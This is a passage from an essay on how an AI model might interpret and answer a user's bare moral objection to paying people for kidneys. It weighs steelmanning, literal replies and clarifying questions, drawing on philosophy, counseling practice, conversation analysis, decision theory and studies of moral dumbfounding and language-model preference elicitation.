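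Zack Davis replied that repairing a flawed criticism is a normal part of looking for the truth. Bensinger himself has acknowledged that the muddle he complains about can be useful, because people can drop a false belief without much embarrassment if a listener pretends they meant the sensible thing all along. He still decided that this sacrificed too much accuracy. The greater difficulty for an assistant is that a description most opponents of kidney sales would accept may not fit this user. Under Bensinger's standard, the assistant therefore shouldn't attribute a reason for objecting to this user, but the standard doesn't cover how to answer them.

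### Translating objections into one's own moral theory

*Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*, a post on LessWrong, describes an ancient Roman who travels to the present and reads a progressive's case for higher unemployment benefits. The Roman finds it absurd to reward people for not working. Then he remembers to be charitable and decides the writer must mean that generous benefits would display the nation's power and please Annona, the goddess of the Roman grain dole. This makes him more open to the policy, but he has learned nothing about equality, which was the writer's reason, and he now thinks his own values are more popular than they are.

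The post was aimed at people who do the same with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge an act by its results. They read a moral argument, say it makes sense once it is framed in terms of consequences, and produce an argument nobody has made before. The post challenges the assumption that the original writer was secretly a consequentialist.

*Deontology for Consequentialists* explains how restating a moral objection can change its meaning. Deontologists judge an act by things other than its results, such as rights, promises, or the kind of act it is. When one of them says that lying is wrong, a consequentialist may take this to mean that lies tend to reduce the number of true beliefs in the world. The two may condemn exactly the same lies and still mean different things. Similarly, even if the animals with spines are exactly the animals with kidneys, "has a spine" doesn't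 mean "has kidneys."

The difference shows up as soon as someone argues back. Suppose the assistant restates "body parts should not be for sale" as a prediction that an organ market would lead people to treat each other worse, and then cites evidence that it wouldn't. The user is unmoved, because they made no prediction, and now looks stubborn in the face of the evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander had a similar experience with people who want to ban things that others might later regret. He gave up restating their arguments in utilitarian terms because he kept attacking them for calculations they had never made. (Readers of the LessWrong post then disagreed about whether Alexander was admitting a mistake or making another attack.)

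An assistant could do this without holding a moral theory, if arguments about incentives and terms of sale were simply the easiest for it to produce. On this topic they may well be, since most proposals for a legal market concern those things.

Defenders can point out that all understanding involves some translation. One commenter on the post about the Roman made this case well, arguing that the Roman misunderstands the progressive but has still found a reason that ought to matter to him, and that he should simply label it as his own.

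Philosophers have also made the translations more exact. If what counts as good can differ between people and over time, even an absolute constraint against lying can be restated as an instruction to maximize the good. But *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* argues that no argument built on this technique seriously threatens a committed non-consequentialist. An exact translation can help the assistant think about the kidney objection in consequentialist terms, but it gives the user no reason to accept those terms.

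### Whose objection it is to finish

The arguments so far concern cases where the assistant wrongly guesses the user's reason for objecting, but the argument from authorship applies even when the guess is correct. Working out why something seems wrong is part of having a moral opinion. An assistant that completes the objection does that work for the user, who ends up with a better argument but may not be able to defend it or extend it to the next case.

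In a 2021 Econlib post, the economist David Henderson defends answering people's arguments as they make them. His example is someone who says that a higher minimum wage would help low-paid workers without hurting any of them. Henderson answers that some would lose their jobs. He could then raise the more sophisticated argument that employers with market power hold wages down, but he prefers to wait and see how the other person responds. He thinks supplying the better argument would skip ahead in the conversation and imply that the person had wanted a higher minimum wage all along and was looking for reasons. He adds that they might seize on the new argument as a rationalization, and that they will get better at thinking if they have to look for an argument themselves.

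Henderson also describes a talk he gave about twenty years earlier, where someone in the audience made an easily refuted argument against a deregulation proposal. The man listened and nodded as Henderson explained what was wrong with it. Then a friend of Henderson's, a strong believer in steelmanning, interrupted to say that the argument was weak and Henderson should address the strong ones. The man seemed to stop paying attention, and the conversation ended. Henderson thinks the interruption hurt the man's intellectual growth, though he says he can't prove it.

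The story is one person's memory of somebody else's expression, and it has another possible explanation. The friend told Henderson, in front of a room full of people, that the man's argument was weak, and spoke as if the man were not there. Criticizing the man publicly or talking about him as if he were absent could have ended the conversation without any steelman. An assistant that says "here is a stronger version of your point" in a private chat does neither. The order of events does carry over to the assistant's case. The man was following a reply to his own argument, and he lost the chance to respond to it.

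The comments under the post contain the best objections. One reader, a teacher, asked whether he was doing his students a disservice by suggesting stronger arguments for their papers. Henderson said no, but admitted that he had a contradiction to resolve. Another reader argued that steelmanning doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, since people can feel that a conclusion is right before they know why. He suggested briefly refuting the stated argument, then moving on to the better one. That would suit many conversations, but the kidney user hasn't stated an argument to refute.

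Work on epistemic injustice, the wrongs people suffer as knowers, gives a more precise account of taking over someone's thinking. Emmalon Davis's *On Epistemic Appropriation* (2018) describes cases in which marginalized people's ideas reach a wide audience but are detached from the people who produced them and benefit the more powerful. In 1851, for example, the Westminster Review published "The Enfranchisement of Women" under John Stuart Mill's name, although scholars now widely believe that Harriet Taylor Mill wrote it. Readers took the essay as evidence of his abilities, and later critics dismissed Taylor Mill's abilities.

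Davis's account fits an assistant's steelman poorly. The assistant credits the user with an idea that isn't theirs, which is nearly the reverse of taking credit for the user's idea. The account also requires that the thinker be marginalized and that the benefits go to the powerful, and neither is necessarily true when a user is discussing kidneys with an assistant. *Rethinking Epistemic Appropriation* (2021) comes a little closer because it adds cases in which outsiders obscure a group's idea by taking it up.

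Emmalon Davis discusses Sojourner Truth, a former slave who campaigned for abolition and women's rights and did not read or write. In 1863 Harriet Beecher Stowe published a magazine piece in which she invented a dialect for Truth, portrayed her as an exotic foreigner and reported her dead. Truth, who lived another twenty years, publicly corrected the piece and sent people to her own book, which she had dictated to a friend, Olive Gilbert. She owned the book and lived on its sales. Other women wrote both texts, but Truth decided what went into the book. Davis quotes the philosophers María Lugones and Elizabeth Spelman, who hold that interpreting one's own life is "integral to leading that life rather than being led through it."

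The comparison also answers part of the argument from authorship. Truth had help with every written sentence and remained the author, so an assistant can help with wording without taking over the thinking. A user who reads a restatement, rejects half of it and extends the rest has also done some of the thinking. The argument is strongest against a reply that completes the objection and immediately refutes it, because the user then has no part in the work.

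### Improving claims that don't deserve it

Repairing a claim can also be unfair to people outside the conversation. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) call an inappropriate improvement of someone's argument an iron man. In their view, a straw man is fallacious when it uses distortion to end a discussion too early or to make the other side look incompetent. Distortion alone isn't enough, since a music teacher who compares a pupil's playing to a tortured cat is distorting it to good effect. An iron man makes the opposite mistake by giving time and standing to an argument that hasn't earned them.

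Their main example comes from a 2012 interview. Lesley Stahl of CBS asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how he reconciled his party's refusal to raise taxes with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised them. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall when Reagan left office. That claim is much easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, and substituting it for his actual claim made Stahl look as if she had got her facts wrong.

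A user might say that paying people for their kidneys is wrong because nobody can live with one kidney. His sister disagrees and has told him, correctly, that people with one kidney usually live normal lives. If the assistant restates his objection as one about pressure on the poor, she will appear to have missed the point, even though she answered exactly what he said.

Aikin and Casey say iron-manning is a mistake when the rebuilt argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful, when the repair would take time that other issues need more, when the response would encourage further bad arguments, or when the repair makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man. They don't oppose the practice in general, because they think a strong opponent is the best test of a view, underrepresented groups may need a generous hearing, and teachers should often help students develop half-formed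 points. The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 3*, the two philosophers' own account of presenting the idea, reports that their commentator James Freeman largely accepted the thesis but criticized the examples.

The kidney sentence on its own does not clearly meet any of the four conditions. It is relevant to a serious debate, it has no earlier critics to misrepresent, and an assistant has plenty of time, although the user's attention is limited. The iron man is better understood as a limit on steelmanning than as a case against it.

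Smith has a broader worry, which he calls sanewashing. A writer who can't honestly make a good case for a position can still argue for it as skillfully as a lawyer would, while believing it's wrong. Suppose a user who simply dislikes foreigners says it's not right that foreigners get "our" kidneys. An assistant could restate this as a principle of reciprocity, under which people who live where they could register as donors should have priority for transplants. That position is arguable, and the user can now repeat it to others instead of saying what they really think.

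But one sentence rarely shows whether somebody is arguing in bad faith, and an assistant that withheld help on suspicion would insult many people who do care about reciprocity. Smith also allows that steelmanning can work among people who all want the truth, or in private with one person the writer hopes to persuade. He objects to it in public argument, which many kinds of people read. A conversation with an assistant is private, so it is closer to his exceptions. But the same assistant may repair many users' arguments in similar ways, and they can publish the results.

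### What the user's words leave open

All these arguments depend on the user having made a specific claim. Henderson's imagined opponent states a premise that can be disputed when he says that a higher minimum wage would have no downside for low-paid workers. One of Henderson's readers proposed the name "point manning" for rebutting exactly what someone states. Another would allow only improvements to a claim that are consistent with what the person said. Neither suggestion helps much with the kidney sentence, because it states a conclusion without an argument, and dozens of different objections are consistent with it.

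Consider again the literal sample reply, which doubted that payment is always wrong and mentioned dying patients and deep-sea fishing. Each part of it depends on an interpretation:

- "Always" treats the claim as having no exceptions. People who say that lying is wrong seldom mean to condemn surprise parties, and the user may have meant something equally loose.
- The deaths of patients count against the claim only if saving lives could outweigh the wrong. For a user who thinks that some things must not be sold whatever the consequences, they show that the rule is costly, which the user may already accept.
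- The fishing comparison answers a worry about physical danger, which the user never mentioned. Someone who objects to selling body parts can reply that a fisherman sells his labor and keeps his organs.

The literal reply therefore replaces whatever the user had in mind with an objection about risk and benefit, without telling the user, just as a silent steelman would. The new objection is also weaker than a steelman would have been. An assistant can avoid nearly all interpretation by saying that it disagrees, or that most countries ban the trade, but neither remark gives the user much to think about.

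The assistant can still follow the policy to a degree by adding as little as possible to the user's claim and marking what it adds as a condition: "If you mean that payment is wrong however the scheme is run, I'd weigh that against the patients who die waiting." This wording attributes no ground to the user and makes its one assumption explicit. A user who objects to the sale itself can see that the condition describes them and explain why the deaths don't settle the matter, but a user who has only an intuition may not know whether it describes them.

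## The case for checking with the user first

A user who objects to paying for kidneys, unlike Protagoras when Socrates spoke for him, is there to answer questions, and can often explain in a few words what an assistant would otherwise have to guess. People who favor checking first think this is reason enough for an assistant to ask what the user means, when it doesn't know, before it argues. The assistant can still improve the objection once they both know what it is.

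### Four ways to check

The check least likely to suggest an answer is an open question, such as "What seems wrong about it to you?" But it leaves the hardest part to the user, who may have given no reason because they couldn't put it into words.

The assistant can also ask the user to choose between two readings of the objection: "Are you more worried about what would happen to the sellers, or about the idea of selling a kidney at all?" If the user's actual worry is that rich patients would outbid poor ones, neither option fits, and the user may pick the sellers because that option is closer.

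Restating the objection and checking it with the user takes even less effort on their part, since they only have to type "yes" if the guess is right. But typing "yes" is almost as easy when the guess is only roughly right, or when the user has no view of their own to compare it with.

A conditional answer doesn't wait for a reply at all:

> If you mean that poor people would sell out of desperation, I think a public scheme with strong protections could deal with much of that. If you mean that a kidney shouldn't have a price, no scheme would help, and we'd have to weigh that against the patients who die waiting.

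The user gets something to think about even if they never write back, though the form gets unwieldy beyond two or three readings.

People use a similar range of checks in ordinary conversation. *Repair in Children's Language Acquisition* (Feurstein and Stoll, 2024) distinguishes open requests ("huh?"), restricted requests ("you saw what?") and restricted offers ("you saw a bird?"). *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared conversations across a broad sample of languages and found a shared system for fixing communication problems. Listeners use the most specific request they can, as the radio station WCBE reported. By that custom, an assistant with a decent guess about the kidney objection should offer it, because "what do you mean?" leaves all the work to the user. The comparison is limited because the kidney user,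 unlike a speaker who can always repeat the word "bird," may never have had the reason the assistant is asking for.

### How counselors restate

Restating what people say is part of the job in some professions. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, a style of counseling for people who are unsure about changing something, often their drinking or drug use. The counselor spends much of each session telling clients what they seem to mean, in statements called reflections.

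Miller, in *How Do Reflection Skills Work?*, says that meaning can get lost when a speaker puts it into words, when the listener hears the words, and when the listener interprets them. An assistant reading text rarely mishears, but the user may still word an objection poorly, and the assistant may still misinterpret it. Reflecting the meaning back lets the speaker compare what the listener understood with what they meant. Miller isn't worried about wrong guesses, because the client will correct them.

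A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said. For the kidney user, it could be "You think it's wrong to pay people for their kidneys." Even a close rephrasing can change the meaning. "You don't think kidneys should be for sale" shifts attention from the payment to the kidney, which leans toward the view that body parts should have no price.

A complex reflection guesses at a meaning or feeling the client hasn't expressed, as in "You're worried about who would end up selling." SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide for counselors, explains how to form one, using the example of a client who says, "I drink because I am lonely." The counselor thinks of several things "lonely" might mean, such as the loss of a spouse or trouble making friends, and considers what the client has said earlier. The counselor then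 offers the best guess ("You drink because it is hard for you to make friends") and waits. If the client elaborates, the guess was probably good; if not, the counselor makes another. A charitable reader also picks a likely meaning, but the counselor treats it as a guess that the client's reply may show to be wrong.

Training notes from UNC School of Medicine (2025) include Miller and Rollnick's advice on how far a reflection should go beyond what the client said. If the client balks, the counselor has jumped too far too fast, and if the conversation goes in circles, the reflections are too simple. In the kidney example, the user might say something like "I never said that" if the assistant has added too much, or "Yes, that's what I just said" if it has added too little.

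Counselors also choose how strongly to restate a client's feelings. UNC School of Medicine reproduces two short dialogues by Miller and Rollnick about a client who dislikes how their mother comments on their parenting. In one, the counselor says the client is "really furious" with her, and the client backs off, saying they aren't that angry because she is their mother after all. In the other, the counselor says "a bit annoyed," and the client answers "I'll say!" and complains about the constant correcting. These are teaching examples, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it, though most people will have seen something similar.

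The assistant might overstate the kidney user's objection as "You don't think a donor should ever receive a penny," and the user would probably reply that covering expenses would be fine. If it understated the objection as "You're a little uneasy about it," the user might answer, "More than uneasy, I think it's disgusting." The assistant learns something about the claim's scope from the first reply and about its strength from the second. Overstating carries a particular risk for an assistant that steelmans, because the strongest version of an objection is often more sweeping than the user's own. If the user then states what they thought all along, the assistant may count that as a concession to its argument.

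Counselors sometimes overstate on purpose. SAMHSA's guide describes a client who can't quit smoking pot because all their friends smoke it. The counselor replies, "So you really can't quit because you'd be too different from your friends," hoping that the client will argue the other side. Bethea (2018), in *Motivational Interviewing Workshop*, gives the same technique for a client who came only because a girlfriend insisted: "That's the only reason why you're here." A restatement can therefore push someone toward a conclusion while looking like plain listening. This is an open part of motivational interviewing, in which counselors are taught to reinforce remarks in favor of change. Such steering is easy to defend when a client wants help with drinking, but the kidney user hasn't asked for help changing their mind. An assistant should therefore guess and wait as counselors do, without steering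 the user.

The evidence for the method also concerns change. SAMHSA cites an analysis of more than 200 randomized trials that found the method effective for substance use disorders. It also cites research in which a higher ratio of reflections to questions predicted better results. These findings suggest clients respond well to reflections, but they don't establish how often the reflections were accurate.

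### What a summary keeps, drops and changes

Sociologists who analyze recorded conversation have looked more closely at what restating does to the original. They call a summary or paraphrase of someone's talk a formulation. According to Heritage and Watson (1979), in *Formulations as conversational objects*, a formulation preserves part of what the speaker said, deletes part and transforms what it keeps. The bare kidney sentence is too short to show all of this, so imagine that the user had written more:

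> It's just not right to pay people for their kidneys. My uncle gave one to his sister, and he'd have been insulted if anyone had offered him money. And you know it'd be people who are broke doing it.

An assistant might answer, "So you're concerned that poor people would be exploited." This summary keeps the sellers' poverty but omits the uncle, the gift and the insult, which were the best evidence that the user objects to the sale itself. It also turns "people who are broke doing it" into exploitation, an accusation against buyers that the user never quite made. The user gave two objections but now appears to have only the one that a well-run scheme could address.

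Heritage and Watson also distinguish the gist of what someone said from its upshot, an implication the listener draws. "So you'd keep the ban" is an upshot that moves the user from a claim about morality to one about law, and the user may not have noticed the difference.

Speakers can reject a bad formulation of what they said, but they prefer to confirm it, since a flat "no" suggests that the other person wasn't listening or didn't understand. Roca-Cuberes, in *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions*, gives an example from a psychiatric interview in a Spanish hospital. A patient had described at length the unusual gift shop she owned, her talent for selling and how important the business was to her. The psychiatrist summed this up as "So you worked as a shop assistant, basically," and the patient said, "Yes yes." Roca-Cuberes argues that demoting her from owner to assistant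 helped the psychiatrist present her problem as one of subordination to her husband.

A restatement is most likely to be slanted when the person making it disagrees with the original view. Yao and Zhang (2023), in *Treatment decision making in psychiatry*, recorded 35 consultations at a clinic in China and found 22 cases where psychiatrists restated what patients had said they wanted from treatment. In 8 of these, the psychiatrist and patient agreed, and the restatement helped establish the patient's wish as legitimate. In the other 14 they disagreed, and the restatement made the patient's position look less legitimate. The sample is small and comes from one clinic, and classifying such remarks takes judgment. Still, an assistant about to defend kidney sales to a user who objects to them is in much the same position as a psychiatrist who disagrees with a patient, and has the same reason to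 distrust its own summary.

An assistant can reduce the tilt by using the user's own words. Knol, Huiskes and colleagues (2020) studied 200 excerpts from the treatment of eight patients with depression in *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy*. Reformulations that transformed what a patient had said tended to close the topic, whereas repeating a key phrase invited the patient to say more. An assistant could repeat "just not right" and ask the user to go on. This would introduce no new vocabulary, and a user with only an intuition could describe it without having to defend it.

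### When a question is worth its cost

Asking takes the user's time, so an assistant needs a way to decide when to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits Paek and Horvitz with treating this in 2000 as a decision under uncertainty, in which the system assigns probabilities to what the user might intend, then compares the expected value of acting with that of asking. OpenAI's guidance to its models, as reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), has a similar structure but leans toward attempting an answer.

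This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule works, and assumes for now that the user has a worked-out reason for objecting. The assistant gives a probability of 0.45 to the reading that body parts should not be for sale, 0.35 to exploitation and 0.20 to unfair access for the rich. Answering only readings the user didn't intend carries a penalty of 10, in arbitrary units, for the user's wasted time and confusion. Covering a second reading adds a penalty of 1.5 because it makes the reply longer. Asking a question first carries a penalty of 3, and the user is assumed to answer it correctly.

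| What the assistant does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answers the likeliest reading | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 |
| Answers the two likeliest readings | 0.20 × 10 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Asks, then answers the right reading | 3 |

Asking is slightly better. If asking carried a penalty of 4 instead, because the user is in a hurry or has already answered two questions, the assistant should cover two readings, which carries a penalty of 3.5. The two options are equal when the penalty for asking is 3.5, which is the most that a perfectly informative answer is worth here.

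The assistant could also cover all three readings, which would remove the remaining chance of a miss. The expected loss from that chance is 2, so adding the third reading helps only if it adds a loss of less than 2. If it added 1.5, like the second, covering all three would bring the total to 3, the same as asking, and would be better than asking if the loss from asking rose at all. But readers tend to lose patience, and if the third reading added 2.5, the total would be 4, which is worse than asking.

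The case for asking depends heavily on the assumption that the user can answer. When a user can't, the assistant has to add the 3.5 for covering two readings to the 3 for asking. Asking is then worthwhile only if fewer than one user in seven is unable to answer. The invented figures in the first section gave a 15 percent chance that the user has no worked-out ground, which is just enough to make covering two readings the better choice. Wrong answers matter even more, because covering two readings is also better if users who answer pick the wrong reading more than 5 percent of the time.

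Users can also correct an assistant after it answers. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that takes this into account. It lists and weights possible intentions, simulates how the user might answer a question or correct a reply, and asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than always asking. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, it often calculated that asking first would bring no benefit.

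User corrections also weaken the case for asking in the kidney example. Suppose the penalty for a misreading is only 4 when the user notices it and says so, and still 10 when they don't. If users catch half of the misreadings, covering two readings has an expected penalty of 2.9, which is lower than that of asking. If they catch all of them, answering the most likely reading has an expected penalty of 2.2. So asking first is most valuable when a mistake would otherwise go unnoticed, and an assistant that states its interpretation has less need to ask. Real users may be worse than simulated ones at noticing that an assistant has misread a moral objection.

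People seem to follow something like this rule without calculating. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When participants didn't know what the customer wanted and the list was long, they were more likely to ask. When the list was short, they tended to recite all of it. A second experiment used requests, some of which could lead to serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, though the effect was small, about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Any uncertainty raised their inclination to ask by about 20 points, and more uncertainty didn't raise it further.

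The kidney sentence resembles the short list if the assistant considers only the two or three most likely grounds for the objection, but it is more like the long list if scope, strength and the law also matter. A sensible policy might be to answer conditionally for each of the main grounds and ask the user only about whatever the answer most depends on.

### Evasion, interrogation and venting

Someone who states a moral view and gets a question back may feel that the assistant is dodging. That complaint is fair if the assistant keeps asking questions and never gives its own view. But it can give its view and ask in the same message: "I lean toward allowing payment under strict rules, though a lot depends on what bothers you about it." The user then has the assistant's position to react to before explaining their own, so an assistant that mainly wants to learn what the user thinks should ask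 first and promise an answer.

Too many questions can also feel like an interrogation. SAMHSA warns counselors about the "question-and-answer trap," in which a string of closed questions leaves the client passively giving short answers. It recommends following each open question with at least one reflection, and preferably two or three. According to UNC School of Medicine, reflections work better as statements because questions provoke more defensiveness. This advice applies less well to text. A counselor can make "You're worried about the sellers" sound tentative, but in print it reads as a claim to know the user's mind, so the assistant should keep a phrase like "I'm guessing."

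For now, assistants are more likely to ask too little than too much. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked for less clarification when they put more effort into reasoning.

Users may not mind a couple of good questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Only 17 percent of that group agreed that answering took extra effort, and the group felt better understood and more satisfied than people who got an answer straight away.

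The experiment also found a drawback that the simple calculation leaves out. Some of the assistant's recommendations broke a requirement the participant had been given, for example by proposing a lock that would arrive after the deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 52 percent of these flawed responses unchanged, compared with 39 percent in the other group, and spent less time reading. They most often accepted mistakes in the parts of the decision they had been asked about, as if they thought those parts were already settled. Part of the effect may come from answers that fitted people's preferences better, and the experiment couldn't separate this from the effect of being asked. Choosing a lock is also very different from judging an ethical argument, but the user in the kidney example may still be less critical of a reply after explaining their objection.

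A third group of users may not want a discussion. Someone who has just read about a broker cheating a laborer out of a kidney may type "it's just not right" to express anger, and doesn't need a list of possible philosophical grounds. Here a simple reflection is probably best, since it acknowledges the reaction and leaves the next step to the user. Such cases are hardly a reason to skip checking, because a steelman followed by a rebuttal would be much worse.

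### Why a confirmed steelman can still be wrong

An assistant can offer the strongest version of a user's objection and continue only if the user accepts it. Readers suggested this kind of check to a LessWrong critic of steelmanning, and some said that a steelman requires the other person's approval by definition. The critic replied that asking for approval doesn't make steelmanning any safer, because a steelmanner who can't reconstruct the other person's argument can't offer it for approval either.

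The critic's evidence was a months-long email correspondence of hundreds of messages, in which the other party kept proposing improved versions of the critic's view and the critic kept correcting them. The critic says the correspondent eventually described his view to a third person as the exact opposite of what he believed. This is one side's account of a quarrel, and the correspondent never called what he was doing steelmanning. But the same thing could happen in the kidney example. If a user who believes that the body belongs to God is offered exploitation, then unfair access, then the erosion of respect for the human body as the reason for the objection, and rejects each one, an assistant could reasonably conclude that the user has no reason at all.

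An exercise by the philosopher Peter Boghossian also supports checking with the user first. He asks two people who disagree to write down their best reasons and then guess each other's. One person who has followed these sessions says the guesses are usually wrong, and couldn't recall anyone saying the other person's guess was better than their own reason.

An assistant can help by checking that it understands the objection before offering any improvement. Another forum commenter imagines a mother whose son was killed by a drunk driver on a short trip and might have lived if he had worn a seat belt. She says it's never safe to be in a car without one. Pointing out that a parked car is safe and then building her a better argument would be insulting. Asking whether she means that the danger is too easy to dismiss, even on a short trip, would probably get a heartfelt yes, because that is what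 she was trying to say, even though it contradicts her "never." If the user rejects one or two restatements, the assistant should stop proposing them and ask the user to explain in their own terms.

A user may still say yes to a restatement that isn't theirs, as the shop owner did. Asking "What have I got wrong?" makes it a little easier to disagree than asking "Is that right?" A test case may work better, because the user has to apply their view instead of approving a description of it. The assistant could ask, "Would it still be wrong if the seller were rich?" Someone who objects to selling body parts will say yes, and someone worried about exploitation will probably say no or hesitate. A user with only an intuition can often answer too, since people can judge a case without a theory. A yes could still reflect several objections, including the worry that rich patients would get the kidneys,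 so the assistant might need a second case to know which one to answer.

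## How well language models recover what a person meant

An assistant can recover the reason behind a user's objection only if the user has one. Psychologists disagree about how often people have a reason in mind when they call something wrong, and much of the dispute concerns a short story about a brother and sister.

### Judgments that outlast their reasons

Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues wrote a story about siblings, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex while on vacation in France. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, keep it secret, feel closer afterward and never do it again. The story was written so that readers could not object to it by pointing to harm. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) describes interviews with 31 University of Virginia students, in which an interviewer argued with anyone who disapproved. At first 20 percent said the siblings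 had done nothing wrong. By the end, after the interviewer had answered the students' reasons for disapproving, 32 percent said so and 68 percent still disapproved.

Haidt's *Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001) describes how conversations about a story of sibling incest tended to go. People mention inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used birth control. They say the siblings will be hurt, though the story rules that out. Many eventually run out of explanations and say, "I just know it's wrong." Haidt and his colleagues call this state moral dumbfounding. 23 people said they couldn't explain their judgment of the incest story, compared with 2 for a story about a man who steals a drug. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are separate processes. Some students were flustered at having no explanation, but others were "comfortably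 dumbfounded."

If the kidney user is like these students, refuting a reason the assistant supplied probably won't change their judgment. The assistant could faithfully restate only that judgment and how strongly the user holds it.

For years, the direct evidence for dumbfounding came from a single study of only a few dozen students, as the doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) noted.

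### Reasons that people drop under pressure

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students did have reasons but that the interview discouraged them from stating those reasons. They first asked 24 students how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83 on average, but the claims that their relationship wouldn't suffer and that nothing bad would follow scored 25 and 20. Someone who doubts that the siblings would avoid harm has an ordinary reason to disapprove.

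The researchers then ran a version of the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. These students could pick reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer argued that no harm had occurred or would occur, and nobody who heard the argument changed their mind. The average number of reasons they picked from the list fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 could believe that the siblings' actions would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students concerned said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

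Ten students added reasons of their own, and six of them began with a bare statement such as "It's immoral." When asked to say more, all six explained that the act broke a moral rule. "It's just not right" may therefore be shorthand for a rule. If so, the best restatement of the kidney objection would be a plain one, such as "people shouldn't sell parts of their bodies," with no theory of exploitation.

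In a third study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who disapproved although they believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that harmless acts can't be wrong. They found four, and after interviews only one still disapproved without a reason and refused to give up any of the conflicting beliefs. The estimate of 1 in 53 is low partly because the study counted anyone who doubted the story as having a reason, even if the doubt hadn't produced the judgment. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm because they already sense that something is wrong. Offering students a list of reasons may also have suggested some to them, though the third study asked an open question instead.

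In the same study, about 71 percent of the students who said that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself gave bad consequences for people in general as their further reason. This complicates the earlier warning against translating moral objections into predictions about consequences. Some users who object to kidney sales by saying that body parts aren't for sale might give a similar reason if an assistant asked them why. Others would not, and the assistant can't tell from a user's first sentence which answer they would give.

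Haidt and Royzman disagree about whether there is a reason to look for, but on either account an assistant shouldn't start by arguing. Royzman's students stopped mentioning reasons they still believed. A user who has just read a confident rebuttal may do the same, and the assistant may wrongly conclude that they had no reason. In the invented example in the previous section, asking was worthwhile only if fewer than one user in seven was unable to answer. Neither Haidt's 68 percent, which would rule out asking, nor Royzman's 2 percent, which would support it, should be used there, because Haidt designed the story to remove the usual reasons for disapproval, and kidney sales leave all of them in place.

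A user's reason may also take shape during the conversation. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that learn people's preferences by choosing the most informative next question. These methods assume that preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, but research in moral psychology gives grounds to doubt both assumptions for moral judgments. If the assistant first asks about a desperate seller, the user could end up with a different objection than if it first asks about rich patients, and might sincerely accept the restatement in either case.

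### Predicting a verdict without knowing the reason

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn someone's moral view by asking questions about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes, using open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented cases for them to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their views instead. Each person then judged a set of new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to that person's answers. The experiment also covered two other subjects, article recommendations and rules for valid email addresses. It had 388 participants in total, with 20 to 30 for each method in each subject.

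On the bread question, the model's predictions were significantly better with the interviews than when it guessed about a stranger, but not significantly better than with paragraphs that people wrote unaided. Yes-or-no questions did somewhat better, but the groups were too small to be conclusive. This suggests that getting the kidney user to say more would help a good deal, and that the form of the question may matter less.

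However, the score measures only whether a model predicts a person's verdicts, not whether it identifies the reasons for them. If a model wrongly attributes the kidney user's objection to a worry about exploitation, it will still correctly predict that they object to sales by an indebted laborer, a refugee and a student behind on rent. The mistake shows only in a case such as a millionaire who sells a kidney for fun. One participant in the bread study would probably have accepted stealing from a large corporation to feed their family, but not to get back at the corporation. The theft is the same in both cases, so a model that hadn't learned what mattered to this person could easily get one of them wrong.

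Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the participants, using invented personal profiles. These simulated people were good substitutes for real ones on articles and email addresses but not on the moral question. Newer models may imitate moral judgment better.

Researchers have also studied the narrower task of finding the unstated premise that connects a reason to a claim. In a 2018 benchmark, models were given a claim and a reason and had to choose between two candidate premises. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the missing premise is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao reported that the language model BERT chose correctly 77 percent of the time, only three points below untrained people. But BERT was relying on cues such as the word "not." When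 they rebalanced the data to remove those cues, it did no better than chance.

Current models reason far better than BERT and can usually find a premise that makes an argument work. For a moral objection, however, several premises will work. "Poor people will be forced into it" supports a ban on kidney sales when combined with the earlier premise that a seller can't get the kidney back, or with the premise that nobody should have to pay the rent with part of their body. Logic can't determine which premise the user had in mind, and a model that reasons better will find more candidates.

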